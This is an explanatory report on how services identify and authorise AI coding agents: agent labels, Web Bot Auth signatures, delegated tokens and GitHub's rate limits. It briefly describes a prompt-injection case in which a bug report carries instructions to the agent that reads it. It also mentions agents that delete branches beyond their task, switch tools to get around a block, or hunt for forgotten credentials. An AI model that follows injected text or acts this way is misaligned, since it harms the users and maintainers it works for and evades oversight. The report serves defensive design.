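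The first client is Ana's agent, which runs in Claude Code and uses the hf tool, so its request includes agent/claude-code. The second is a backup script that a colleague wrote years ago using curl, and its request has no label. The third belongs to a thief who found the token in a log. The thief sets CLAUDECODE to 1 and runs the same hf command as Ana's agent, so the request also includes agent/claude-code.

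If the Hub blocked labelled requests, it would stop Ana's agent but not the backup script. It would stop the thief only once, because the thief would then remove the variable and try again. Ana's agent might also get around the block, without intending to deceive. If hf failed, the agent could try curl, which sends no label.

Trusting labelled requests would be worse. If the Hub gave them higher limits or fewer checks, the thief would get the same privileges as Ana's agent, and the harmless backup script would get none. No rule based on the label can distinguish the thief from Ana, because their labels are identical. The Hub would do better to look at the token. A token that covers one repository doesn't give the thief access to the employer's other models, and the Hub could warn Ana about a download from an unfamiliar address.

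The documentation of *agenthint*, another library that detects agents, states this limit directly, describing the library's purpose as "user experience decisions, not authentication, authorization, sandboxing, or policy enforcement". A signed request, as in the proposed Web Bot Auth standard, would make a client's name much harder to copy, although a client could still decline to give one.

Hugging Face does give special treatment to some clients it knows. In August 2026, the research institute Ai2 (2026) announced that the Hub's standard rate limits would no longer apply to its traffic, as part of an expanded partnership. Hugging Face can contact Ai2 if something goes wrong, and no client can obtain the exemption by setting an environment variable.

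### Could the label be used against honest agents?

A maker might reasonably worry that declaring an agent makes it easier to turn away. The research on agent-targeted cloaking found that this already happens on the general web. HUMAN Security also reports that more of its customers are enforcing policies on AI agents, which gives makers some reason to expect stricter treatment in future. However, those policies can allow agents as well as block them, and the company has an interest in reporting this trend because it sells tools for controlling automated traffic.

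The label is also less voluntary for users than for harness makers. A maker decides whether to register a harness and which variables to set, and the library then labels requests automatically. Many users have probably never heard of the label. Those who have can remove the variable before running a command and still get the output designed for agents by adding an option.

Hugging Face has a practical reason not to penalise labelled agents, because makers could stop the labels by removing the variable in their next release. But Hugging Face could come to value a quick reduction in load more than good statistics. Its registration guide mentions the leaderboard and the links but contains no commitment about how the Hub will treat labelled requests.

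Hugging Face would lose little by promising that labelled and unlabelled requests will face the same limits and permission checks. The Hub could still restrain a heavy agent, because a cap on requests per account applies to agents and scripts alike. The promise should also rule out better treatment for labelled agents. If they got higher limits, anyone with a large download to run would have a reason to set the variable, and the agent usage figures would soon include many scripts.

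## Web Bot Auth: signed requests from automated clients

Anyone can copy Hugging Face's label for agent traffic because it is only text. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would make an automated client's name much harder to fake. The client's operator signs each request cryptographically, and the service checks the signature before accepting the name.

An operator first generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The operator uses the private key to create a signature for a text, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

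### The key directory and the three headers

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of the protocol. Thibault Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for its customers, and Sandor Major works for Google.

Under Web Bot Auth, an operator lists its public keys in a key directory, a small file on its own website. Every operator uses the same path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. A service fetches the file over HTTPS, which also confirms the domain it came from.

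Each signed request carries three extra HTTP headers. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the client signed, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The Signature header holds the signature.

The signature covers at least the service's hostname and the Signature-Agent header. The operator can have the client also sign the method (GET for a download), the file path and other parts of the request. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature expire within 24 hours.

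Web Bot Auth identifies an operator by its web address rather than its key, so the operator can replace a key by publishing the new one beside the old one and later removing the old one. Services that recognize the operator by its address don't have to change anything.

### A signed package download

Suppose a company hosts coding agents on its own servers and publishes its keys at agents.example. Ana uses one of these agents for her help-desk program, and it needs a package called sort-messages from a registry at registry.example. The agent's request looks like this, with long lines broken and long values cut short:

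```
GET /packages/sort-messages-2.1.0.tgz HTTP/1.1
Host: registry.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000300;
    keyid="poqkLGi...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

"@authority" is the standard's term for the host name. To make the signature, the client writes out each listed part on its own line and signs the resulting text:

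```
"@method": GET
"@authority": registry.example
"@path": /packages/sort-messages-2.1.0.tgz
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": (the whole Signature-Input value after "sig1=")
```

The registry then works through five steps.

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is "web-bot-auth" and that the signature covers the Signature-Agent header. It may reject a request whose headers it cannot read.
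2. It compares the two times with its own clock. This signature is good for five minutes, from 14:13:20 to 14:18:20 UTC on 21 September 2026.
3. It looks for a key with the stated fingerprint among those that agents.example has published. If it has no current copy of the directory, it fetches one, and it must not follow a redirect to another address.
4. It writes out the signed text again, using the method, host name and path of the request that actually arrived.
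5. It checks the signature against that text with the public key. If someone has changed the path to fetch a different package, the text no longer matches and the check fails.

The result can be verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that the registry could not determine whether the signature was valid, perhaps because the directory was unreachable. Meunier and Major advise services to treat such a request as neither trusted nor forged. If the request is verified, the registry can count the download against a limit for agents.example and send the file.

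Looking up the key is the easiest step to get wrong. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at thief.example and sends the registry a properly signed request. The registry stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names agents.example in the header. A registry that searched its stored keys by fingerprint alone would accept the signature and attribute the request to agents.example, whose operator would have no way of noticing. The draft therefore requires services to look up the address and the key together.

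The registry also fetches a file from an address that a stranger supplied, much as Hugging Face's dataset workers followed references in uploaded files. An attacker could supply the address of a machine inside the registry's network. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private network addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch.

### From two drafts to a working group

Meunier published the first two drafts in April 2025, one on the key directory and one on signing. They built on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests. Meunier (2025) also released a working demonstration in which a browser extension acted as the crawler and two programs checked its signatures. Dennis Jackson asked on the mailing list why the drafts did not use DPoP, an existing way to tie access tokens to keys. Meunier replied that DPoP could also work, but that message signatures seemed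 a better first attempt because they already had rules for turning a request into text and nobody had yet settled which parts to sign.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, approved the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. The group planned to submit its main specifications for final review by 30 April 2026 and its operational advice by 31 August. It missed the April date, and in September the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed all three milestones with no documents attached.

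The members had not agreed on what they were trying to achieve. At a meeting in Montréal on 4 November 2025, less than two weeks after the approval, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. The chairs skipped the detailed presentations. According to the IETF minutes (2025), David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that "perhaps we jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. This dispute probably caused much of the delay.

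On its July 2026 agenda, the IETF (2026) allotted 40 minutes each to message signatures and a rival proposal for anonymous credentials. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's draft became a working-group document. The group is now developing it as a possible standard, but could still change it substantially. Some clients already in use send an older form of the Signature-Agent header, so services may have to accept both forms.

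Attention has since moved to the people behind the agents. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a new coalition was taking agent identity to the IETF, but did not name its members.

### What an operator could put on its card

A service can verify a client's name without knowing what the client is for or how many requests it is likely to send. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators publish this information in a short file called a Signature Agent Card. Operators can include a contact address, the location of their keys and their purpose for collecting data. They can also state whether the client responds to a user's request or scans sites by itself, and how many requests to expect.

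The example card gives an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100. Over five minutes, the average comes to 3,000 requests, which was the Hub's September 2025 limit for file downloads without an account, and the maximum comes to 30,000. A hub's staff could use the card to anticipate this traffic and agree a higher limit with the operator, or ask for a lower request rate. If the client then sent 500 requests a second, the staff would know that something had probably gone wrong, because the operator expected no more than 100.

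The expected rate is more useful than the stated purpose because a service can check it by counting requests. The service has to take the operator's word for the purpose, since a signature on the card can confirm who wrote it but not whether it is true.

The proposal is also unfinished. As of June 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues had not settled how to write the expected rate or how a service should ask a client to slow down. Nearly every field is optional. Cards are easier to adopt because they build on a file format that some login systems already use, so an operator with such a file already has a valid card.

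The fields suit crawlers better than coding agents. "Purpose" covers what the operator does with the data it collects, and no field is meant for an agent that uploads packages or pushes code. An agent that starts at a user's request counts as a "fetcher", even if it later exceeds its task, as Ana's agent did when it deleted the old branches.

Services could find cards through public lists, which anyone may publish on a code host or web server. Each service would choose which lists to use. A list could save a small registry from researching every operator, but its maintainer would gain some say over which operators get attention.

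### Who signs, and where the key would live

Meta, one of the largest operators of automated clients, has slowly started to sign its requests. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that signatures began to appear around 12 October 2026 on some requests from Meta's AI agent Muse and its crawler Meta-WebIndexer. DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed the signatures, which Meta had not announced. Few of the requests were signed by the end of the month, so a site that rejected every unsigned request in Meta's name would have turned away most of the genuine ones.

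A service can check signatures itself or leave this to a proxy, a server that receives traffic on its behalf. A proxy can fetch an operator's key directory once and use it for many sites. Cloudflare runs a public demonstration server, and implementations exist in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, so a registry could build on existing work.

The working group is designing for websites that mainly serve people. Its charter excludes "content not intended for human consumption" and gives HTTP APIs as an example. Most package installs and model downloads use these APIs. A registry could still adopt the protocol, since the signature travels in ordinary HTTP headers, but the group has no duty to solve registry-specific problems, such as how to sign a very large upload. The protocol also would not cover developers who push code over SSH, a common alternative to HTTP.

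Coding agents raise a further difficulty because many run on the user's own machine. A company that hosts agents can keep its private key on its servers. If Claude Code signed requests locally with Anthropic's private key, that key would have to be on every customer's laptop, and any customer could extract it. Giving each developer a separate key would avoid this, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person.

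The maker of the harness could instead send requests through a server that signs them. That would add a network hop to every download and let the maker see what its customers fetch. Ana's employer could also sign traffic from its own network with its own key. The registry could then identify the employer but not the harness, which may be more useful because the employer can find the machine causing trouble.

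### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A service can safely give privileges to a signed name, but not to a self-declared label. If a hub raises the download limit for agents.example, a script that merely claims that name doesn't get the higher limit. Hugging Face already offers higher limits to large customers that register their network addresses, but a customer that moves to another cloud provider has to register new ones. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that bots on rented servers lose their reputation whenever their addresses change. With signatures, the operator would keep its reputation.

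The protocol is much less useful for keeping bad clients out. A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". An attacker can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If the registry blocks that address, the attacker can set up another.

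The signature also does not identify the user or the individual agent. Suppose the agents behind the three pushes to Ana's repository, including the thief's, all run on the service at agents.example. All three pushes would arrive with valid signatures from the same operator. If the code host blocked the signed name to stop the thief, it would also block Ana and every other customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem for websites, which see the intermediary and not the person behind it. Credentials that name both the user and the agent are an attempt to solve it.

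Even a credential of that kind would not reveal intent, since a hijacked agent still has a genuine operator and user. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues more broadly that a site cannot decide whether to admit a client from its identity alone.

An agent can avoid identifying itself by leaving its requests unsigned. OpenAI's agents had no reason to sign theirs during the July intrusion, and Hugging Face could not have inferred much from the missing signatures because most web requests have none. Meunier and Major write that a service that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". It would have to rely on addresses, accounts and behaviour instead.

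### Stolen keys and copied requests

A thief who obtains an operator's private key can sign requests in its name. The draft provides no way to revoke the key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory, and each service will keep accepting it until its stored copy of the directory expires. The example directory in the draft lets services keep a copy for 24 hours, so a stolen key could work for up to a day after its removal. By contrast, a service can immediately cancel an access token it issued.

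When an operator discovers that a key was stolen, it has to publish a working directory without that key. If it took the whole directory offline, services would go on accepting the stolen key, because they must keep their stored keys when a fetch fails. Without that rule, a brief outage would disable all of the operator's clients.

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the service allows a signed client to do. If the signature only raises a download limit, the thief gets faster downloads at the operator's expense. If the signature replaced an access token, the damage would be far worse, because the stolen key would grant access, as the signing key stolen from Hugging Face did. A registry that adopts Web Bot Auth should therefore keep requiring a token wherever it requires one now.

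Someone can also copy a signed request, perhaps from a log, and send it again without having the key. How much the copy is worth depends on which parts the client signed:

| Parts signed, besides the operator's address | What a copy allows until the signature expires |
|---|---|
| Host name | Any request to that host |
| Host name, method and path | The same action at the same path, possibly with different content |
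| Host name, method, path and a digest of the content | The same action at the same path with the same content |

A digest is a short fingerprint of the content that changes if the content does. In the sort-messages example, the signature covers the method and path and expires after five minutes, so a thief who copied it could use it only to download the same package again within that time. If the client had signed only the host name and set the recommended maximum lifetime of 24 hours, the thief could attach the copy to any request to the registry for a day. To copy the signature, the thief would need access to one of the machines that handle the request, because encryption hides the headers in transit.

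A service can prevent reuse by requiring a nonce, a random value that it accepts only once. The draft lets each service decide whether to require one. Nonces are a burden for a large registry, because all of its servers would have to share an up-to-date record of the values they had seen. The registry could reasonably skip them for public downloads, since sending the same package twice does little harm, but it should require both a nonce and a signed digest for uploads. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests are downloads, and because a client would otherwise have to hold each upload in full before sending it, which is a real drawback for large models.

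### Fast lanes and gatekeepers

Signing is voluntary, but clients may have little choice if large services favour those that sign. Nottingham records the worry that every bot might eventually need to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and push the market towards a few large operators. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor argued that hidden bots and the sites trying to detect them would carry on as before, so the standard would mainly create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers".

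Gillmor also raised the case of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. It might want a bot to check the prices that anonymous shoppers see, but a shop that recognised the bot could show it different ones. Similarly, a researcher who scans a package registry for malicious code needs the same files as everyone else, but an attacker who controlled a download server could send clean files to any scanner that identified itself.

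The working group's charter addresses the problem, but less firmly than its draft did. The *DRAFT Charter* required that the design "should not introduce any new ‘choke points’" around the identity of automated clients. In the approved version, the group promises to consider the burden on clients and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web.

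Meunier agreed in Montréal that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said it was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet. The September draft partly supports this aim. An operator needs only a web address where it can publish a key, not approval or earlier contact with a service. Signatures would reduce the advantage of large operators, which can already buy their own blocks of network addresses, while a small operator on rented servers may inherit a bad reputation from a previous tenant.

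This addresses the worry about technical barriers well, but it leaves open who decides which names deserve better treatment. A new operator's address has no reputation, and the charter rules out work on tracking or assigning reputation. Services and proxies will therefore judge operators by their own rules. A proxy that protects many sites, such as Cloudflare, could shut a small operator out of all of them at once. Cloudflare staff helped write both the signature draft and the card proposal. In Montréal, John Levine compared the situation to email, where systems for judging senders are still imperfect after three decades of development.

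A registry could limit the harm by keeping its allowance for unsigned clients high enough for ordinary installs and publishing the conditions for a higher allowance. Small clients would then lose little by not signing. Most of these services already require an account for uploads, so this matters mainly for public downloads.

Some of the critics would rather not name the client at all. A proposed header called Signature-Key would, among other things, let a client sign under a pseudonym, so that a service could recognise a returning client without knowing who ran it. Pauly (2026) opened a call for adoption of the proposal in February.

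*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that a client first register with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the client belongs to a real company or charge it a fee. The anchor then gives the client an endorsement. When the client visits a new site, it proves that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one, and receives a credential that allows a certain number of requests. The site learns which anchor vouched for the client, but not which client it is.

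This would let a package registry limit one heavy downloader behind a shared network address without blocking everyone else there. But the registry could not contact the operator of a faulty agent, ban that operator alone or find out what it had downloaded. A client might also obtain several credentials if registration were easy. Rescorla and Barnes describe the proposal as early work that has not had much security analysis.

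Anonymous credentials would not remove the gatekeepers either. A client that visits many sites needs credentials that most of them accept, which is simplest when there are few anchors. A small operator would no longer have to worry about a registry singling it out, but it would still need an anchor to accept it.

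## Delegated credentials that name both the agent and its user

With a Web Bot Auth signature, a code host can identify the company that runs an agent, but not the person the agent is working for. If Ana gives an agent her ordinary personal access token, the host can identify Ana but cannot tell that an agent is making the requests. A delegated credential would identify both Ana and the agent, and list what she has allowed it to do.

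### When an agent borrows a person's token

Giving agents personal credentials has "quickly become a common pattern", according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST.

When an agent uses Ana's token, the host cannot slow the agent down or cut it off without doing the same to her, as with the shared credential for OpenAI's package mirror. If the agent deletes a branch, the host records the deletion as Ana's.

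If Ana gave the agent a separate personal token, she could cancel its access without affecting her own. But the host would have no reliable way to distinguish that token from her others, so it could not apply a rule only to agents, such as requiring a person to confirm every deletion.

### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with a model, its own ID. An ID for the model alone would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares the instance ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to look up that plane's history.

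The ID combines an identifier, such as a system name followed by a session number, with further information, which could include documentation, reports of past incidents and the IDs of any agents the session started. If Ana's agent started four others to work on parts of a task, a code host could trace a bad change by one of them back to her session.

One of their examples is an agent that malfunctions on several services at once. A service can cancel the agent's access token, but this stops the agent only on that service. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, every service can report it to the company that runs it, which can then shut it down. This works only if the company responds and the agent presents its ID. An attacker's agent could leave the ID out or copy another agent's, so the issuer would have to sign each ID and tie it to one session.

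Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, and they would still let agents without an ID use a service. They propose an automated service to issue IDs for agents that people run on their own machines, since those people have no outside company to do it. The service would be like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

Existing login systems do not always distinguish a program from its running copies. If Ana starts twenty copies of an agent and one goes wrong, a host that receives only the program's name cannot identify the faulty copy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that two IETF groups discussed this problem at their latest meeting. The problem affects OAuth, the standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another.

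### Three tokens and five steps

An ID identifies an agent but doesn't permit it to do anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to add permissions, building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for logging in.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to fix a bug in the help-desk program, and the code host has adopted this scheme. The exchange would work as follows:

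1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or her employer's login system. The provider issues a user ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. Ana registers the agent with the provider, or her harness does so automatically. The agent gets an agent ID token, which contains a unique identifier and perhaps a description of the agent's limitations.
3. Ana signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their fingerprints, along with the actions she permits and an expiry time. It can also include an address where services can check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
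4. The agent sends its request to the code host with these tokens.
5. The host checks the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together and compares the request with the permitted actions. It accepts a change to the help-desk code and refuses to delete another project.

The fingerprints would prevent a thief from attaching Ana's delegation token to a different agent's ID. A thief who copied all three tokens might still be able to use them, unless the host also required proof that the sender held the agent's private key. NIST recommends this kind of proof for tokens in general.

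A simpler version uses token exchange, an existing OAuth extension. As *AI Identity* (2026) describes it, the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the server that issues tokens. The server returns a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. For Ana's agent, the contents might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "bugfix-agent-7" },
  "scope": "help-desk:read help-desk:propose",
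  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790003600
}
```

The "sub" field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" names the agent. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry, an hour apart. The host can now limit this agent's requests separately, cancel its access without affecting Ana's other tokens, and record that the agent acted for her.

The token does not mention the bug because limits on tasks, such as "fix this bug", are harder to enforce than limits on resources, such as "change files in this repository". South and colleagues draw this distinction and recommend building on resource limits, which ordinary software can enforce. A code host can easily check which repository a request would change, but it would have to understand the code to judge whether the change fixes the bug.

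### Thirty-two drafts and no agreed problem

There is still no standard way to use these fields for agents. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications offer building blocks but no consistent way to represent one party acting for another.

At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth group on 1 June, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, which Fletcher had asked Claude to find and evaluate. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained of seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem. Critics had made a similar complaint about Web Bot Auth seven months earlier.

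Two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other is by Dick Hardt, who told the June meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents and that three deployments of his proposal were already running. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. An older draft, Senarath and Dissanayaka's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), would have had users approve a specific agent when they gave permission, but it expired in February 2026.

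*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has advanced further. An IETF group that works on identity for software had adopted it by September. The proposal combines existing standards instead of creating a new protocol. It requires a unique identifier for every agent, recommends short-lived credentials and rejects permanent API keys. It also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. The harness attaches them to requests instead, so a malicious instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

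In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), with software development as one of the suggested uses. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project was still at the planning stage then. Its initial scope covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Public model hubs and package registries have to deal with those external agents, so the first results will probably help their corporate customers more than the services themselves.

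Agents that act for several users are another unsolved problem, which the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists among the questions for future work. If Ana and a colleague share an agent and Ana leaves the company, the agent should lose her permissions but keep the colleague's. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a research system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains valid.

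A code host like GitHub can do a good deal without waiting for a standard, because it issues and checks its own tokens. Standards matter most when one organisation has to accept another's tokens.

### Attribution and temporary tokens at GitHub

GitHub's cloud-based Copilot coding agent already works under its own name. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author. The commit message includes a permanent link to the session logs, where a reviewer can find out why the agent changed a line.

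The agent also signs every commit, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified", according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. The signature matters because anyone can type any name into a commit's author field. Signing also lets the agent work in projects that accept only signed commits, which it couldn't do before.

This system covers only GitHub's own agent. If Ana runs a different agent on her laptop, its commits normally carry her name. Some harnesses add a line naming the harness, but Ana can remove it. Attribution helps maintainers find and reverse an agent's changes afterward, but the agent's token determines what it can change.

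GitHub Agentic Workflows, another GitHub product, runs coding agents on automated jobs such as sorting bug reports or investigating failed tests. Developers used to have to create, store and periodically replace a personal access token for the agent. The agent can now use the temporary token that GitHub creates for each workflow run.

The temporary token covers the repository that contains the workflow, with the permissions the developer lists in the workflow file. It stops working when the job ends, so a copy left in an old log is useless.

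By default, the agent can only read, so the program that reads strangers' text cannot write to the repository directly. If the agent proposes a change, another job scans the proposal for threats, and a separate job with a narrow write token applies it. A firewall also blocks outgoing traffic except to approved websites.

The temporary token represents the workflow run, not a person. The workflow therefore keeps running if Ana leaves, and her employer can pay for the agent's AI use directly. But her permissions no longer limit the agent. If a stranger can start a workflow by opening a bug report, the agent acts with the workflow's permissions, even though the stranger may have none. The developer therefore has to consider who can start the workflow as well as what it can do.

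### One bug, two tokens

Suppose the help-desk repository is public and a user reports that messages without a subject line crash the program. Ana asks an agent to fix the bug.

She could give the agent her classic personal token, which has full access to her thirty repositories and no expiry date. Or she could give it a delegated token that lasts one hour and lets it read the help-desk repository, upload a branch and propose a change. A rule on the main branch requires a maintainer's approval. The possible damage differs considerably:

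| | Classic personal token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Private code the agent could leak | All four of the employer's private repositories | None |
| Code it could alter or delete | Unprotected branches in thirty repositories | Unprotected branches in one repository |
| Useful life of a stolen copy | Until Ana notices | At most an hour |
| Effect of cancelling the token | Stops everything else that uses it | Stops only this agent |
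| Name in the host's records | Ana | The agent, acting for Ana |

Even with the delegated token, the agent can delete a colleague's unfinished work from an unprotected branch, because GitHub grants permission to upload a branch as part of write access to the repository's contents. The maintainers therefore need branch rules as well as a narrow token.

Ana could get much of this protection today from a fine-grained personal token limited to one repository. The delegated token adds the agent's name, which the host needs to set rules for agents. It could also be easier to use, because a harness could request a new one for each task. Ana would have to create a personal token by hand, and she would probably make it last longer to avoid having to replace it.

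### Approval by habit

A delegated token is only as narrow as the permission the user gives. If the agent keeps asking for more access, the user may start clicking "allow" without reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one.

South and colleagues suggest that users describe the agent's limits in ordinary language. A model would translate the description into exact rules, and the user would check them before they take effect. This would be easier than choosing from a long list of permissions, but the user could miss a mistake in the translation. An attacker might also trick the model into writing rules that are too permissive.

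A code host could reduce the number of decisions Ana has to make by starting each task with access to one repository and no power to merge or delete. She would then have to approve something only when the task needed more permissions, so she would have more reason to read each request.

The narrow token also has to be the only credential the agent can reach. If Ana's classic token is in a settings file on the same laptop, the agent may find it and use it when the delegated token fails. NIST warns that agents with strictly limited access may look for forgotten credentials, and OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale in July. For agents on a user's own machine, NIST suggests a sandbox, a sealed environment where the agent can reach only what its task requires.

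### A bug report written for the agent

An agent with the right permissions can still follow malicious instructions. WeScale's *Agents IA et MCP* reports that in May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs opened an issue in a public GitHub repository with text aimed at the agent that would read it. An attacker could do the same to Ana by adding a sentence to the report about the subject line.

If the sentence told the agent to copy private code into a public reply, the delegated token would prevent the leak because it would not let the agent read the private repositories. But the attacker could ask for a "fix" that also forwards every customer's message to an outside server. The agent has permission to propose changes to that code, so the host would accept the proposal and correctly record that the agent made it on Ana's behalf. The maintainers would then have to notice the extra lines themselves.

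The leak is harder to prevent in some tasks, such as when the agent needs to read a private repository to understand the bug and then reply to the public report. Each action is reasonable alone, but together they give the agent a way to publish private code. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a similar example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email but does not forbid combining the two. To prevent the leak, the host would have to track what the agent had already read. A cruder solution is to have an agent investigate the bug without permission to publish, and let a person write the reply.

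*Bounded Agents* also notes that recording who delegated to whom does not narrow anyone's access. If Ana's agent hands the testing to a second agent, the second agent's token can list both agents and still grant every permission the first had. The server that issues this token should remove any permissions that testing doesn't need, such as proposing changes.

### Who can see the delegation records

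Records that connect people to their agents can reveal a lot about those people. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal much less.

South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. If the goal is to fix an unpublished security flaw in a login page, anyone who can read the token or the code host's logs learns that the flaw exists. The host does not need the goal to check permissions, so leaving it out would be safer.

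Anyone can see attribution in public projects. An employer or recruiter could use GitHub's co-author lines to work out which public changes Ana delegated to Copilot, and roughly when. Some maintainers will want this information when they review code, but they could get most of the benefit from a label that identifies the agent, with Ana's name visible only to the project and the host.

An identity provider may learn even more, because it can see which services an agent logs in to. South and colleagues suggest giving the user a different pseudonym on each service. This adds complexity but makes it harder for the services to combine their records, although the provider could still connect the pseudonyms. South and colleagues also discuss credentials that the user stores and presents directly, disclosing only the necessary details, so that no single provider has to take part in every login.

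For many requests, the service does not need to identify the user. Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent has permission without identifying who gave it. A package registry that lets anyone download a public package has no reason to identify the agent's user, but when an agent publishes a package, the registry needs to be able to identify the person responsible.

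## GitHub: coding agents, capacity and rate limits

A code host that can distinguish a user's agent from the user can set separate limits for each. GitHub has had a pressing reason to do so since late 2025, when coding agents began increasing its traffic faster than it could add machines.

### From a tenfold plan to a thirtyfold one

In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at the time. In a post of 28 April, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, attributed the change mainly to a sharp rise in agent-driven development since the second half of December.

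Monthly commits, or saved sets of changes, had peaked at 1.4 billion by April and reached 2.9 billion by August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* gives a later figure of 7.4 billion a month, six times as many as a year earlier. The increase since August is so large that the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

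Agents also started 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) in September, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent. These figures imply a total of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September, so agents account for a little over half of the increase. Some of the rest probably comes from people who write code with an agent's help and open the pull request themselves.

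Growth only partly explains GitHub's outages. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reported figures obtained from GitHub showing that its load had grown about 3.5 times over two years. Competitors such as GitLab and Bitbucket presumably faced a similar rise and had fewer outages. GitHub was also moving from its own data centres to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is difficult even when traffic is steady. Fedorov wrote that the growth in commits "does not excuse" the August outages.

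### One pull request, a dozen systems

Suppose Ana's agent opens a pull request with a fix for the help-desk program. GitHub stores the new commits, checks the agent's permissions, tests for conflicts with the main branch and applies the branch's rules. It also starts a workflow, updates the search index, and notifies the maintainers and any outside programs that follow the project. Fedorov lists twelve systems that a pull request can touch, including the underlying caches and databases.

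If a test fails, the agent may push a fix a minute later, while a person might not return to it until the next morning. Each fix makes GitHub repeat much of this work, so the number of pull requests probably understates the load agents add.

Because the systems depend on each other, a fault in one can spread. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes a partial network failure that cut some connections between a GitHub region and its databases. The service that assigns workflow jobs to machines kept waiting for replies instead of timing out quickly. The waiting calls piled up until the service ran out of memory and restarted. Its jobs then moved to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity for them and began failing too.

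Automatic retries make an overload worse. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and 1,100 arrive. It refuses 100, and clients retry those a second later, alongside 1,100 new requests. The service then receives 1,200 and refuses 200. By the tenth second it receives 2,000 and refuses half of them, although the rate of new requests has not changed. If that rate then falls to 900 a second, the backlog of retries keeps the service overloaded for nine more seconds. Real services often do worse, because refusing a request also uses some of their capacity.

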